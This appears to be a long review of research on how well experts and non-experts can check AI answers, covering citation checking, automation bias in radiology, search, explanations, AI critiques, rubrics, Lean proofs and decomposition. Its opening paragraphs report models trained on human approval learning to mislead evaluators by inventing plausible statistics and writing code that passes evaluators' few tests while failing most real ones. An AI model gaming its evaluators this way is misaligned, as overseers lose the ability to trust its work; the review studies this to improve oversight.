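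Training made the model's errors harder to see. Before training, the model might defend one option at the start of an answer and the other at the end, which anyone could spot. Afterward, it argued more consistently and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. Its incorrect programs were harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. One program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the model's program for the same problem before training passed 58% but often failed the evaluator's first test.

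When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding answers that look right, not from this kind of training itself.

The time limit turned the readers into something like non-experts, though the evaluators were not ignorant people. A passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of an hour's reading, and they had three minutes, enough to look for a quotation but not to know the text. The researchers did not vary the evaluators' ability or the time allowed, so the experiment can't show how much either would help. The models were also very small by today's standards, and the reward for programming was much cruder than one a developer would use now.

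Evaluators might miss errors even with more time. Participants in the study by Kaufman and colleagues apparently worked at their own pace, yet they accepted half of the incorrect assertions after spending about a minute and a half on each. The experiment did not compare models before and after training, so it can't show whether training on human judgements made those errors harder to see.

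## What do experts miss?

Many of the car experts trusted articles full of errors, and many of the historians misjudged websites, but they may not have known those particular subjects well. Asking people about something they certainly know, such as their own research, is a harder test of domain expertise.

### Scientists and their own papers

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) studied how ten scientists and engineers from NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, evaluated AI answers. Each chose three papers they had written and asked twelve questions about them. An AI system retrieved passages from the papers and wrote answers with citations. The participants thought aloud as they read the answers, first without guidance and then with a list of 34 questions about possible errors.

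The scientists caught many errors without the list. One had asked what a diffractive optic is, and the system replied that it changes light through "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion". Most laypeople would have missed the error, but the scientist pointed out that such an optic works by diffraction, as its name suggests.

All ten scientists compared the answers with their papers, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. Another noticed a false citation by chance because the scientist's own name was wrong in it. The table shows how many scientists reported each of a selection of the errors.

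| Error | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the paper's main point | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Made up a citation or part of one | 1 | 8 |

(The second column apparently counts only new reports. The paper's text names five of the eight scientists in the last row.)

The scientists always used the list on their second look, so they might have found some errors simply by looking again. But they found few new errors of most other kinds, so the list probably helped by prompting them to check the citations.

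Finding these errors took no special knowledge. When the researchers tested the system on their own papers, it cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. The librarian in the engine example could have caught both. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the scientists did not know how often chatbots invent references, and that checking the references was too much work for a two-hour session.

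Nobody counted all the errors in the answers, so the study can't show what share the scientists missed. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, was also small and old. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but evaluators who rarely see false citations may stop looking for them.

### Criteria that run together

The scientists found the 34 questions tiring, and evaluators given a set of criteria don't always judge each one separately. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators rated answers from four chatbots in three rounds. The evaluators were communication researchers on the study team. They didn't specialise in the subjects of the questions, which ranged from the Oscars to bus passengers' rights, so the study is about educated people with good information skills rather than domain experts.

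In the first round, the evaluators scored each answer on criteria such as correctness, depth, relevance and bias. Their comments showed that they often confused these criteria, for example by treating correctness as a matter of depth. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators had reduced the criteria to a few overall impressions of how complete, clear and natural an answer was. The second round replaced the names of the criteria with plain questions, but some confusion remained. Evaluators also gave credit for length and the number of references, even when the references were poor.

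In the third round, the evaluators only had to report errors. One question asked about changes in a UNESCO charter that did not exist. Gemini correctly said so, then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators objected.

Oliveira and colleagues argue that evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks grew denser. The evaluators did report being overwhelmed, but the trend is hard to establish because the questions and forms changed between rounds, and the number of questions fell from ten to seven to six. A copying mistake had also spoiled the citations in the first round's materials, which probably helps explain why evaluators paid more attention to references in the second.

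The finding that criteria merge is more convincing, although it is based on the researchers' interpretation of comments from three people. It may also explain why the NASA list worked better. Evaluators can give a definite answer about whether a paper has a table 19, but depth, relevance and completeness overlap even when people apply them carefully.

### Skilled at one task, confident at another

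The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from opposing traditions, one sceptical of expert intuition and the other impressed by it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is predictable enough to learn from and the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities.

A professional can meet these conditions for some tasks but not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. In their example, financial analysts may be good at judging a firm's commercial prospects but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Their confidence can carry over from one task to the other, because neither they nor the people who consult them can easily tell where the skill ends. According to UC Irvine lecture notes on the same idea, auditors, nurses and physicians appear on both of psychologist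 James Shanteau's lists, one of professions whose experts judge well and one of professions whose experts judge badly.

The NASA scientists fit this pattern in part. They had spent decades learning how their instruments and materials behave, but had far less experience of how chatbots fail. Checking more AI answers might teach them little without feedback on the errors they overlooked. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their study can't show whether the scientists thought they had checked enough. The programmers tested by Kaufman and colleagues are better evidence of misplaced confidence, because they were about equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong.

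### Marking exams and overseeing a marker

Overseeing an AI system is also a separate task from doing the work it has taken over. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops with twelve people who had experience grading in computer science or psychology. Some were undergraduates who had worked as tutors, and others were doctoral students. They had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that OpenAI's o4-mini model had graded, about 15 seconds per answer.

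The researchers asked participants to oversee the system, but most began grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything," one complained. Another said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits. Many found the work frustrating, and some felt useless.

Afterwards, they suggested checking only some of the answers, such as those given no points or full points, or those from students who had narrowly failed. Checking the narrow fails makes sense because an error there matters most to the student. But they were guessing that the AI makes more mistakes at the extremes, and grading experience doesn't show whether that is true. An overseer needs to know the system's weaknesses to judge that, and several groups asked for confidence scores or an explanation of how the AI had reached its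 marks.

Faas and colleagues cite a framework by Sterz and colleagues in which an effective overseer needs four things: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which fatigue can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly. Subject expertise meets only part of the knowledge requirement.

The workshops did not measure how many grading errors people caught, so they don't show that regrading is a poor way to catch them. Regrading is probably the most thorough check for any single answer. But if people regrade the answers, the AI saves them no time, and nobody can regrade well in 15 seconds per answer.

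### Near-experts and deep experts

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined how much an evaluator's depth of knowledge matters. They hired five freelancers, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, to judge long research reports written by AI systems, and compared their judgements with those of a language model that scored the same reports.

The near-experts and deep experts were largely the same people. As near-experts, four computer scientists each picked five existing questions in or near their field and judged reports on them. As deep experts, all five freelancers wrote five questions each on topics they knew very well, ideally from their own research, and judged the resulting reports.

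The table shows how often the human and the automated judge agreed on which of two reports was better, or that they were tied.

| Basis of comparison | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Relevance of the passages | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether each citation supports its claim | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Whether each claim has full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

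The automated judge matched near-experts better overall, but matched deep experts better on relevance. Hwang and colleagues suggest that language models have enough knowledge to estimate how a general researcher would assess a report, but can't reproduce a specialist's demands. A deep expert may know the literature on a claim and expect the report to cite more of it.

This is plausible, but the data are thin, with only 60 pairs of reports for near-experts and 75 for deep experts. A new calculation from these figures puts the standard error at about 8 points for the 8-point gap in overall agreement and about 9 points for the 11-point gap on relevance, so chance could easily produce either gap. The two conditions also used different questions, and Hwang and colleagues had to replace one of the AI systems, Elicit, whose reports had caused much of the disagreement in an earlier round.

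If the automated judge matches near-experts because it overlooks the same things, a developer who validates it against near-experts will find nothing wrong.

In a follow-up, the freelancers reviewed 151 cases where they and the automated judge had disagreed about relevance. They saw the judge's rationale where there was one, and could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. In both conditions they kept their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. Some switches may have been corrections, since a good explanation can teach a near-expert something. The study did not establish who was right, so it can't distinguish learning from undue deference.

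### When an AI suggests the answer

Medical studies can separate the two, because researchers know the correct diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort breast X-rays into the standard categories that guide further care. The radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was correct for all of the first ten images, which gave them a reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA.

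| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists classified images correctly more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still misclassified over half of them. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems.

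Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists never read the images without suggestions, so the study can't show how many they would have got wrong anyway. A newer British experiment made that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that ten readers judged images unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Their median detection rate for cancers the tool had missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with it. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same experiment, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

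But readers did better with the tool on the healthy cases it had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% unaided. One possible reason is that experts can inspect and reject a mark, but the tool leaves no mark on a cancer it misses. Eye-tracking fits this explanation, since readers looked slightly less closely at the cancers the tool had missed. However, readers may also have become more reluctant to call women back in the second round, which would lead them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy cases, so the tool may not be responsible for the whole change.

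False alarms from the AI misled inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of nine readers looking for aneurysms, or bulges, in the brain's arteries. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers rated it as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune, but the result is a reason not to assume that specialists follow every bad suggestion.

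Experts can also be too resistant to AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) examined diagnoses of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it, and less likely to let the AI correct a wrong one.

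All of these experiments included far more AI errors than a radiologist would normally see. They also tested brief suggestions about images, whereas a chatbot adds fluent reasons for its answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that such language makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it reviewed had tested this directly.

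### Would more experts help?

If one expert misses errors, a developer could hire several and combine their judgements, but this is expensive. Hwang and colleagues paid an average of $31 an hour. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, which cost about $25. Rating relevance, coverage and citations as well took 90 minutes, or about $47. Many specialists would charge much more.

The experts also often disagreed with each other. When two of them compared the same reports on randomly assigned questions, they gave the same verdict only 55% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% when the comparison was limited to one strong and one weak system, so some of the disagreement came from reports that were about equally good. The agreement rate also depends on how ties are treated, because Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert saw a tie and the other saw a winner.

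Other disagreements reflect what people want from an answer. One freelancer favoured reports that were relevant and covered the expected points, while another gave more weight to whether citations fully supported the claims. Some of the NASA scientists wanted full technical detail that others dismissed as verbose. Averaging over more experts will give a steadier ranking, but that ranking may not suit any of them particularly well.

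Adding experts helps even less with errors that most of them don't look for. If one scientist in ten checks citations without prompting, as in the NASA study, a developer would need 22 scientists for a 90% chance that at least one checks, and the others could still outvote that scientist. With the list of questions, eight out of ten found false citation details. The one-in-ten figure is very rough, but telling experts what to look for would be far cheaper than hiring another 21.

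Hwang and colleagues' study also suggests that researchers check citations strictly when that is their task. In the study, 15 researchers in AI and language processing judged whether cited passages supported 80 claims. When a researcher and the automated judge disagreed about whether a claim had full support, the researcher found the support incomplete in 85% of cases.

The strongest reason to pay specialists is that they notice when an answer misreads a paper or misses its main point. Nearly all of the NASA scientists caught such errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues propose that software could check citation details and page numbers first and leave those harder judgements to experts. That would save the experts time, but they might look less closely at anything the software hadn't flagged, as the mammogram readers did where the AI had marked nothing.

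## Can search, explanations and AI critiques help non-experts check content?

Specialists are too expensive to check most AI answers, but developers can give non-experts some of what specialists have. Non-experts can use a search engine to find other people's knowledge, an AI critique to locate possible errors, and a list of criteria to see what an expert would look for. Each of these could help them check content, but they could also trust it without checking, for example by accepting a link as evidence without opening it. The main danger is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI answer.

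### Search

Search lets an evaluator compare an answer with something a more knowledgeable person wrote. The librarian in the engine example could do this by opening the handbook. This works if someone has published the relevant fact and the evaluator can recognise it. Lateral reading helps people choose a reliable page, but they still have to understand what it says.

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) shows how little search can help non-experts with hard questions. Specialists wrote 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same subject answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Skilled non-experts, who had or were studying for PhDs in other subjects, answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. They could use the whole web and spent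 an average of over half an hour on each question.

These non-experts usually failed to pick the right answer from the four options. The question writers tried to make the questions hard to answer with a search engine, so the result doesn't apply to most of what people ask chatbots. AI models have long since outperformed both groups on these questions, but that doesn't change the finding about people. Someone who uses a search engine to check a chatbot's answer to a hard question outside their field faces much the same task.

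Search is more useful for everyday facts. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online workers whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Workers who could search the web were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several workers was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker with its own search engine scored 87.7%. (If most of the sentences were accurate, a worker who approved everything would also score well, so these percentages don't show how many errors people caught.)

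### Explanations

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and an evaluator could in principle test those reasons. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared reading these explanations with reading the evidence directly. Their 80 participants decided whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge, and one example was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and the planet has more than 13 moons.

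One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT (which was right about 78% of the claims), both, or two ChatGPT explanations arguing for opposite verdicts.

| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
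| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people did about as well with an explanation (74%) as with passages (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

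Participants who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One roundabout claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then explained that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can catch this contradiction without knowing who Hughes was. However, the explanations came from GPT-3.5, and newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so this check is likely to catch fewer errors now.

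Seeing arguments for both sides protected people from wrong explanations but also removed much of the benefit of right ones. They most often chose the side that seemed more convincing, which isn't the same as checking the facts. One participant thought the supporting argument was "trying too hard".

Si and colleagues conclude that adding an explanation to the passages brings no benefit. Weighting the figures in the table by how often ChatGPT was right gives about 77% for the combination, compared with 73% for passages alone. With only 16 people in each group, chance could easily produce that difference, but the study also can't rule out a small benefit.

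AI arguments can also mislead people when someone intends them to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and it substantially changed beliefs in both directions. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative. They weren't trying to check anything, but the result is a reason not to treat a persuasive explanation as evidence that an answer is right.

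### Links that people could open

Si and colleagues put the passages on the page, whereas chatbots usually provide links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how links and explanations affect people's answers. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious AI model called Theta. Theta was right half the time, though nobody told the participants. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

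| What Theta's answer included | Participants agreed when it was right | Participants agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

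Explanations increased agreement with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link, and only 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered one.

When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click and 19.5% for those without links. Some of the difference may be because more careful people click more. In these cases, participants who clicked still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

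Some participants treated links as a sign of quality. Twenty-nine said they had rejected an answer because it had no links, and one called missing links "a red flag". This habit would have misled them with a chatbot that attached irrelevant links, like those in the Search Arena data. Another 45 said they had trusted the linked page over Theta when the two disagreed, which is a check of content.

Kim and colleagues also found that three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which simple division shows is about half. Participants still agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions seem to have helped some people reject wrong answers,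 but the comparison rests on only three questions, which might have differed in other ways.

The best design depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, people were most accurate with links alone, at about 53%. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, explanations with links would have been best, at about 74%, but people who accepted every answer would have scored 90%. These are new calculations from the table. When an assistant is very reliable, rejecting right answers can lower people's accuracy more than catching wrong ones raises it.

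### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues looked for help that would avoid this trade-off. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict and a confidence level. They showed different parts of this output to different groups of workers. They examined the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, on which its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

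Workers who saw the quotations, the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than workers without help, even though the researchers had warned them in several places that the output could mislead them.

Workers scored higher with only search results and selected quotations than with no help, both when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%), though chance could explain the second difference. This was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. Search results without selected quotations made no detectable difference, so the benefit seems to have come from finding the right sentence on a web page.

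Workers had to decide for themselves whether the quotations supported the AI's sentence, which is about as close to a real check of content as non-experts get in these studies. The software guaranteed that the quotations were word for word, but the AI chose them and could choose a misleading one. The method also suits short factual claims better than arguments that a reader needs training to follow.

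Jain and colleagues then used the AI's judgments for the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of workers with quotations for the rest. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. However, no person checks the sentences where the AI is confident but wrong.

In a later round, quotations no longer made workers from the same pool significantly more accurate, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Without help, the workers scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%, perhaps because they had improved with practice or because the weaker ones had left. Either way, testing a tool once doesn't show that it will keep helping.

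### AI critiques

A critique can show the evaluator where to look. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives the example of a program that should open files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT wrote code that checks whether a file's address starts with those characters. The critique pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. An evaluator who would never have thought of this can confirm it by running the code on a file in a folder called "/safedir2".

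To train the critic, CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the model to write critiques that would get high ratings. Because the bugs were planted, the raters knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. The contractors also sometimes lacked relevant knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, so they were partly non-experts on the code they reviewed.

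In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but added them less often. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by contractors alone, but no more than CriticGPT's critiques. The contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than reviews by contractors alone.

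The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, other contractors read the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had already reported a problem. A persuasive critique might also have convinced some contractors of a problem that wasn't there.

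Everyone who used CriticGPT in these tests could program or was a paid rater, so the study doesn't show how well a critique works for someone who can't test it. For that person, a critique is another AI explanation, and a confident complaint about a V-engine answer could be as wrong as the answer itself.

Even experts have trouble catching an AI evaluator's errors. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts review an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. If the system made errors in 100 of 1,000 assessments, experts with those rates would catch 44 errors and raise 90 false alarms, so about two thirds of their objections would be mistaken. They also rarely acted on their doubts, revising their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong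 (21%).

Presentation can also fool AI evaluators. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading AI models on pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments that were identical except for one planted design flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choices varied with the order of the proposals. They favoured specific detail and conventional methods even when these contained the flaw. A model that critiques content for a non-expert may therefore share some of the non-expert's weaknesses.

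### Criteria written by experts

Experts can turn some of what they know into criteria before anyone sees an answer. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, a dietitian set a limit on added sugar, which someone who knows nothing about nutrition can apply by reading the cereal box. The limit also helps the evaluator notice omissions, because it shows that an answer about cereal should address sugar. A broader criterion, such as "the advice is nutritionally sound", would still require the evaluator to know about nutrition.

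*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes replacing rating scales for health answers with specific yes-or-no questions. An AI model selected the questions relevant to each answer. The change increased agreement between evaluators and halved the time that both experts and non-experts needed.

More agreement doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Ten people may agree that an answer mentions the patient's cholesterol without any of them knowing whether what it says about cholesterol is true. A better test would plant errors and count how many of them non-experts catch with and without the questions. The list of 34 questions that helped NASA scientists find false citations is encouraging, but those scientists already understood the papers.

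Most recent research gives the criteria to AI models instead of people. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports that yes-or-no criteria curated by clinicians raised an AI evaluator's agreement with a separate panel of six medical experts from 0.291 to 0.876, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *ResearchQA* (2025) found a much smaller benefit for research questions. Experts agreed with each other more often than the best AI evaluator agreed with them, and criteria narrowed this gap from 12.7 to 9.6 percentage points. The clinicians' involvement may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differed, and it is easier to agree on whether an answer meets a specific criterion than on which of two answers is better.

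An expert's most useful contribution may be the answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had AI models grade exam answers from Taiwan. With the official answer and detailed criteria, cheap models graded about as consistently as expensive ones. On 12 of the questions, removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well reduced the models' agreement from 0.888 to 0.628 and raised the scores they gave.

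Lin's result suggests that a grader with no official answer to compare against becomes less consistent and more generous. It doesn't show that criteria are useless, because Lin did not test criteria without the official answer. There were no human graders, but non-experts may have a similar problem, since people who ask a chatbot a new question don't have an official answer either.

Writing criteria for every question would take a lot of expert time. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and AI models grade legal answers, calls expert-written criteria the bottleneck. AI-generated criteria have so far done worse than expert-written ones in direct comparisons, though the models had no reference solution to work from.

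Experts could instead write general standards that apply to many questions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, does this for answers about the news. Interviewers ask senior experts to assess particular AI answers and explain their reasoning, and a small group turns the interviews into standards. Other experts apply the standards to a set of examples. Engineers then adjust an AI evaluator until it matches those experts' decisions as closely as possible.

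On new examples, the evaluator's decisions about poor sources agreed well with the experts', scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two AI coding tools that wrote their own standards scored 0.03 and 0.30. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the engineers had repeatedly adjusted the evaluator using the experts' decisions, while the tools had no such examples and only one chance to revise. Some of the evaluator's advantage may come from those examples and not from the experts' reasoning. The evaluator was worse at judging the sourcing of whole answers, where its scores correlated at only 0.37 with the experts'.

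Goldfarb and colleagues have so far tested the method on source quality and political neutrality, but not on factual accuracy. Source quality was the easiest to put into rules, since a list can show which outlets a government controls. But a false sentence can cite an excellent source, so an automated score that covers only sourcing and neutrality could give non-experts a reliable version of a check they could partly do already, but still leave them unable to tell whether the answer is true.

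### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, software can check an argument completely. People or AI models write a mathematical statement and its proof in the programming language Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says that no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on, which is the problem Lean addresses. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean* that the trusted core of the software is small and that other programs can check the proofs independently.

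A proof checker catches invalid steps, which even programmers often missed in the study by Kaufman and colleagues. An evaluator who can't follow a proof can run the checker to learn whether the proof is valid. Unlike a critique or an explanation, the checker's result doesn't depend on how well the argument is written.

Even a fully verified proof may not answer the user's question, because the problem may have been mistranslated into a formal statement. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give the AxiomProver system a problem in ordinary language, which its model translates into Lean before looking for a proof. A separate checker then verifies every step of the proof.

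A careless translation into Lean could produce a valid proof of a wrong answer. Suppose someone asks whether two different whole numbers can have a difference of zero. They can't, but Lean's subtraction for natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and a translation that uses it could lead to a proof that the answer is yes. A user who sees only that the proof passed would miss the error, though someone who knows Lean would probably notice it.

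Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, but it requires knowing both the mathematics and Lean. A non-expert could ask a chatbot to translate the statement back into English, but would then have to trust that translation.

OpenAI's mathematics papers show how far this kind of checking has spread. In August 2026 the company published ten results with Lean files (Willison, 2026). In October it released 722 manuscripts, about 45% of which came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For the rest, readers still have to follow the argument or trust someone who has. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributed the withdrawal to a sign error. A proof checker would reject a step with the wrong sign, but not a wrong sign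 in the statement being proved.

Most AI answers have no formal version to check. Lean can't prove that a drug is safe for a particular patient, or that carmakers choose V-engines to save space.

The words "formal proof" can also become a surface feature. In February 2026, a member of a Lean forum pointed out that OpenAI had announced a formal proof of a physics result without explaining what the proof was or what language it was in (Lean community, 2026). According to the physics paper, someone had checked the solution by hand, which may well have been enough, but readers of the announcement had no formal proof to run.

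## Does breaking an answer into smaller parts help?

Decomposition means splitting an answer or a task into parts that an evaluator can judge one at a time, in the hope that someone who can't judge the whole can judge the pieces. It resembles the way proof-checking software handles a long proof, by checking each small step separately.

The chatbot's answer about V-engines is three fluent paragraphs long, and a casual reader has no reason to stop at the false sentence, which says V-engines mostly go into vehicles "in which space is not an issue." If software lists every claim separately, the reader sees that claim on its own and can look it up. The reader could also check how the cylinders are arranged and whether a V6 is shorter than an inline six.

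The reader would still need a mechanic to check other claims. Suppose the answer adds that the user's car shakes because it has a V6. A reader can confirm that V6 engines are harder to balance than inline sixes, but worn engine mounts also cause shaking, and only someone who knows engines can tell which explanation fits this car. Splitting the answer doesn't make that claim easier to judge, but it shows the reader what to ask the mechanic.

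### Rating one claim at a time

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of checking whether a summary is faithful to its source. The 120 summaries, of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, averaged a little over 200 words. In the usual method, three raters each scored the whole summary. In the other, three raters marked every clause as faithful or not, and the score was the share of clauses marked faithful.

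Raters' scores for the same summary were closer together with the second method. On a 100-point scale, their standard deviation fell from 14.0 to 7.8 on average, and from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories. Some of this drop comes from averaging. An average of twenty yes-or-no judgements usually varies less than one overall impression because mistakes partly cancel out. Closer scores therefore don't prove that raters judged any particular clause better.

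In a separate test of accuracy, Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses, left another 50 alone, and found that raters classified 93% correctly. But the errors were simple, such as a wrong name or an added "not", and the raters had the source in front of them. The raters were freelancers with relevant professional experience, because the researchers considered non-experts unsuitable for the task. Almost all of those questioned said they had to read the entire source before judging any part of the summary.

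Checking whether a claim is true is harder than checking whether it matches a document. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked six physicians to rate 300 answers to patients' questions. Doctors wrote a third of the answers, and two AI models wrote the rest. The physicians rated some answers as a whole and others by looking at up to six sentences one at a time. The table shows how well the physicians agreed with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

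| What physicians judged | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Whether it warns of risks | 0.24 | 0.27 or 0.43, depending on the scoring |

Splitting the answer into sentences increased physicians' agreement on correctness, which they can often judge from one sentence, but reduced their agreement on relevance, because a sentence that seems irrelevant alone may make sense in context. The result for correctness calls for some caution because nearly every sentence was correct. Physicians who approved every sentence without reading it would have had perfect agreement on this measure.

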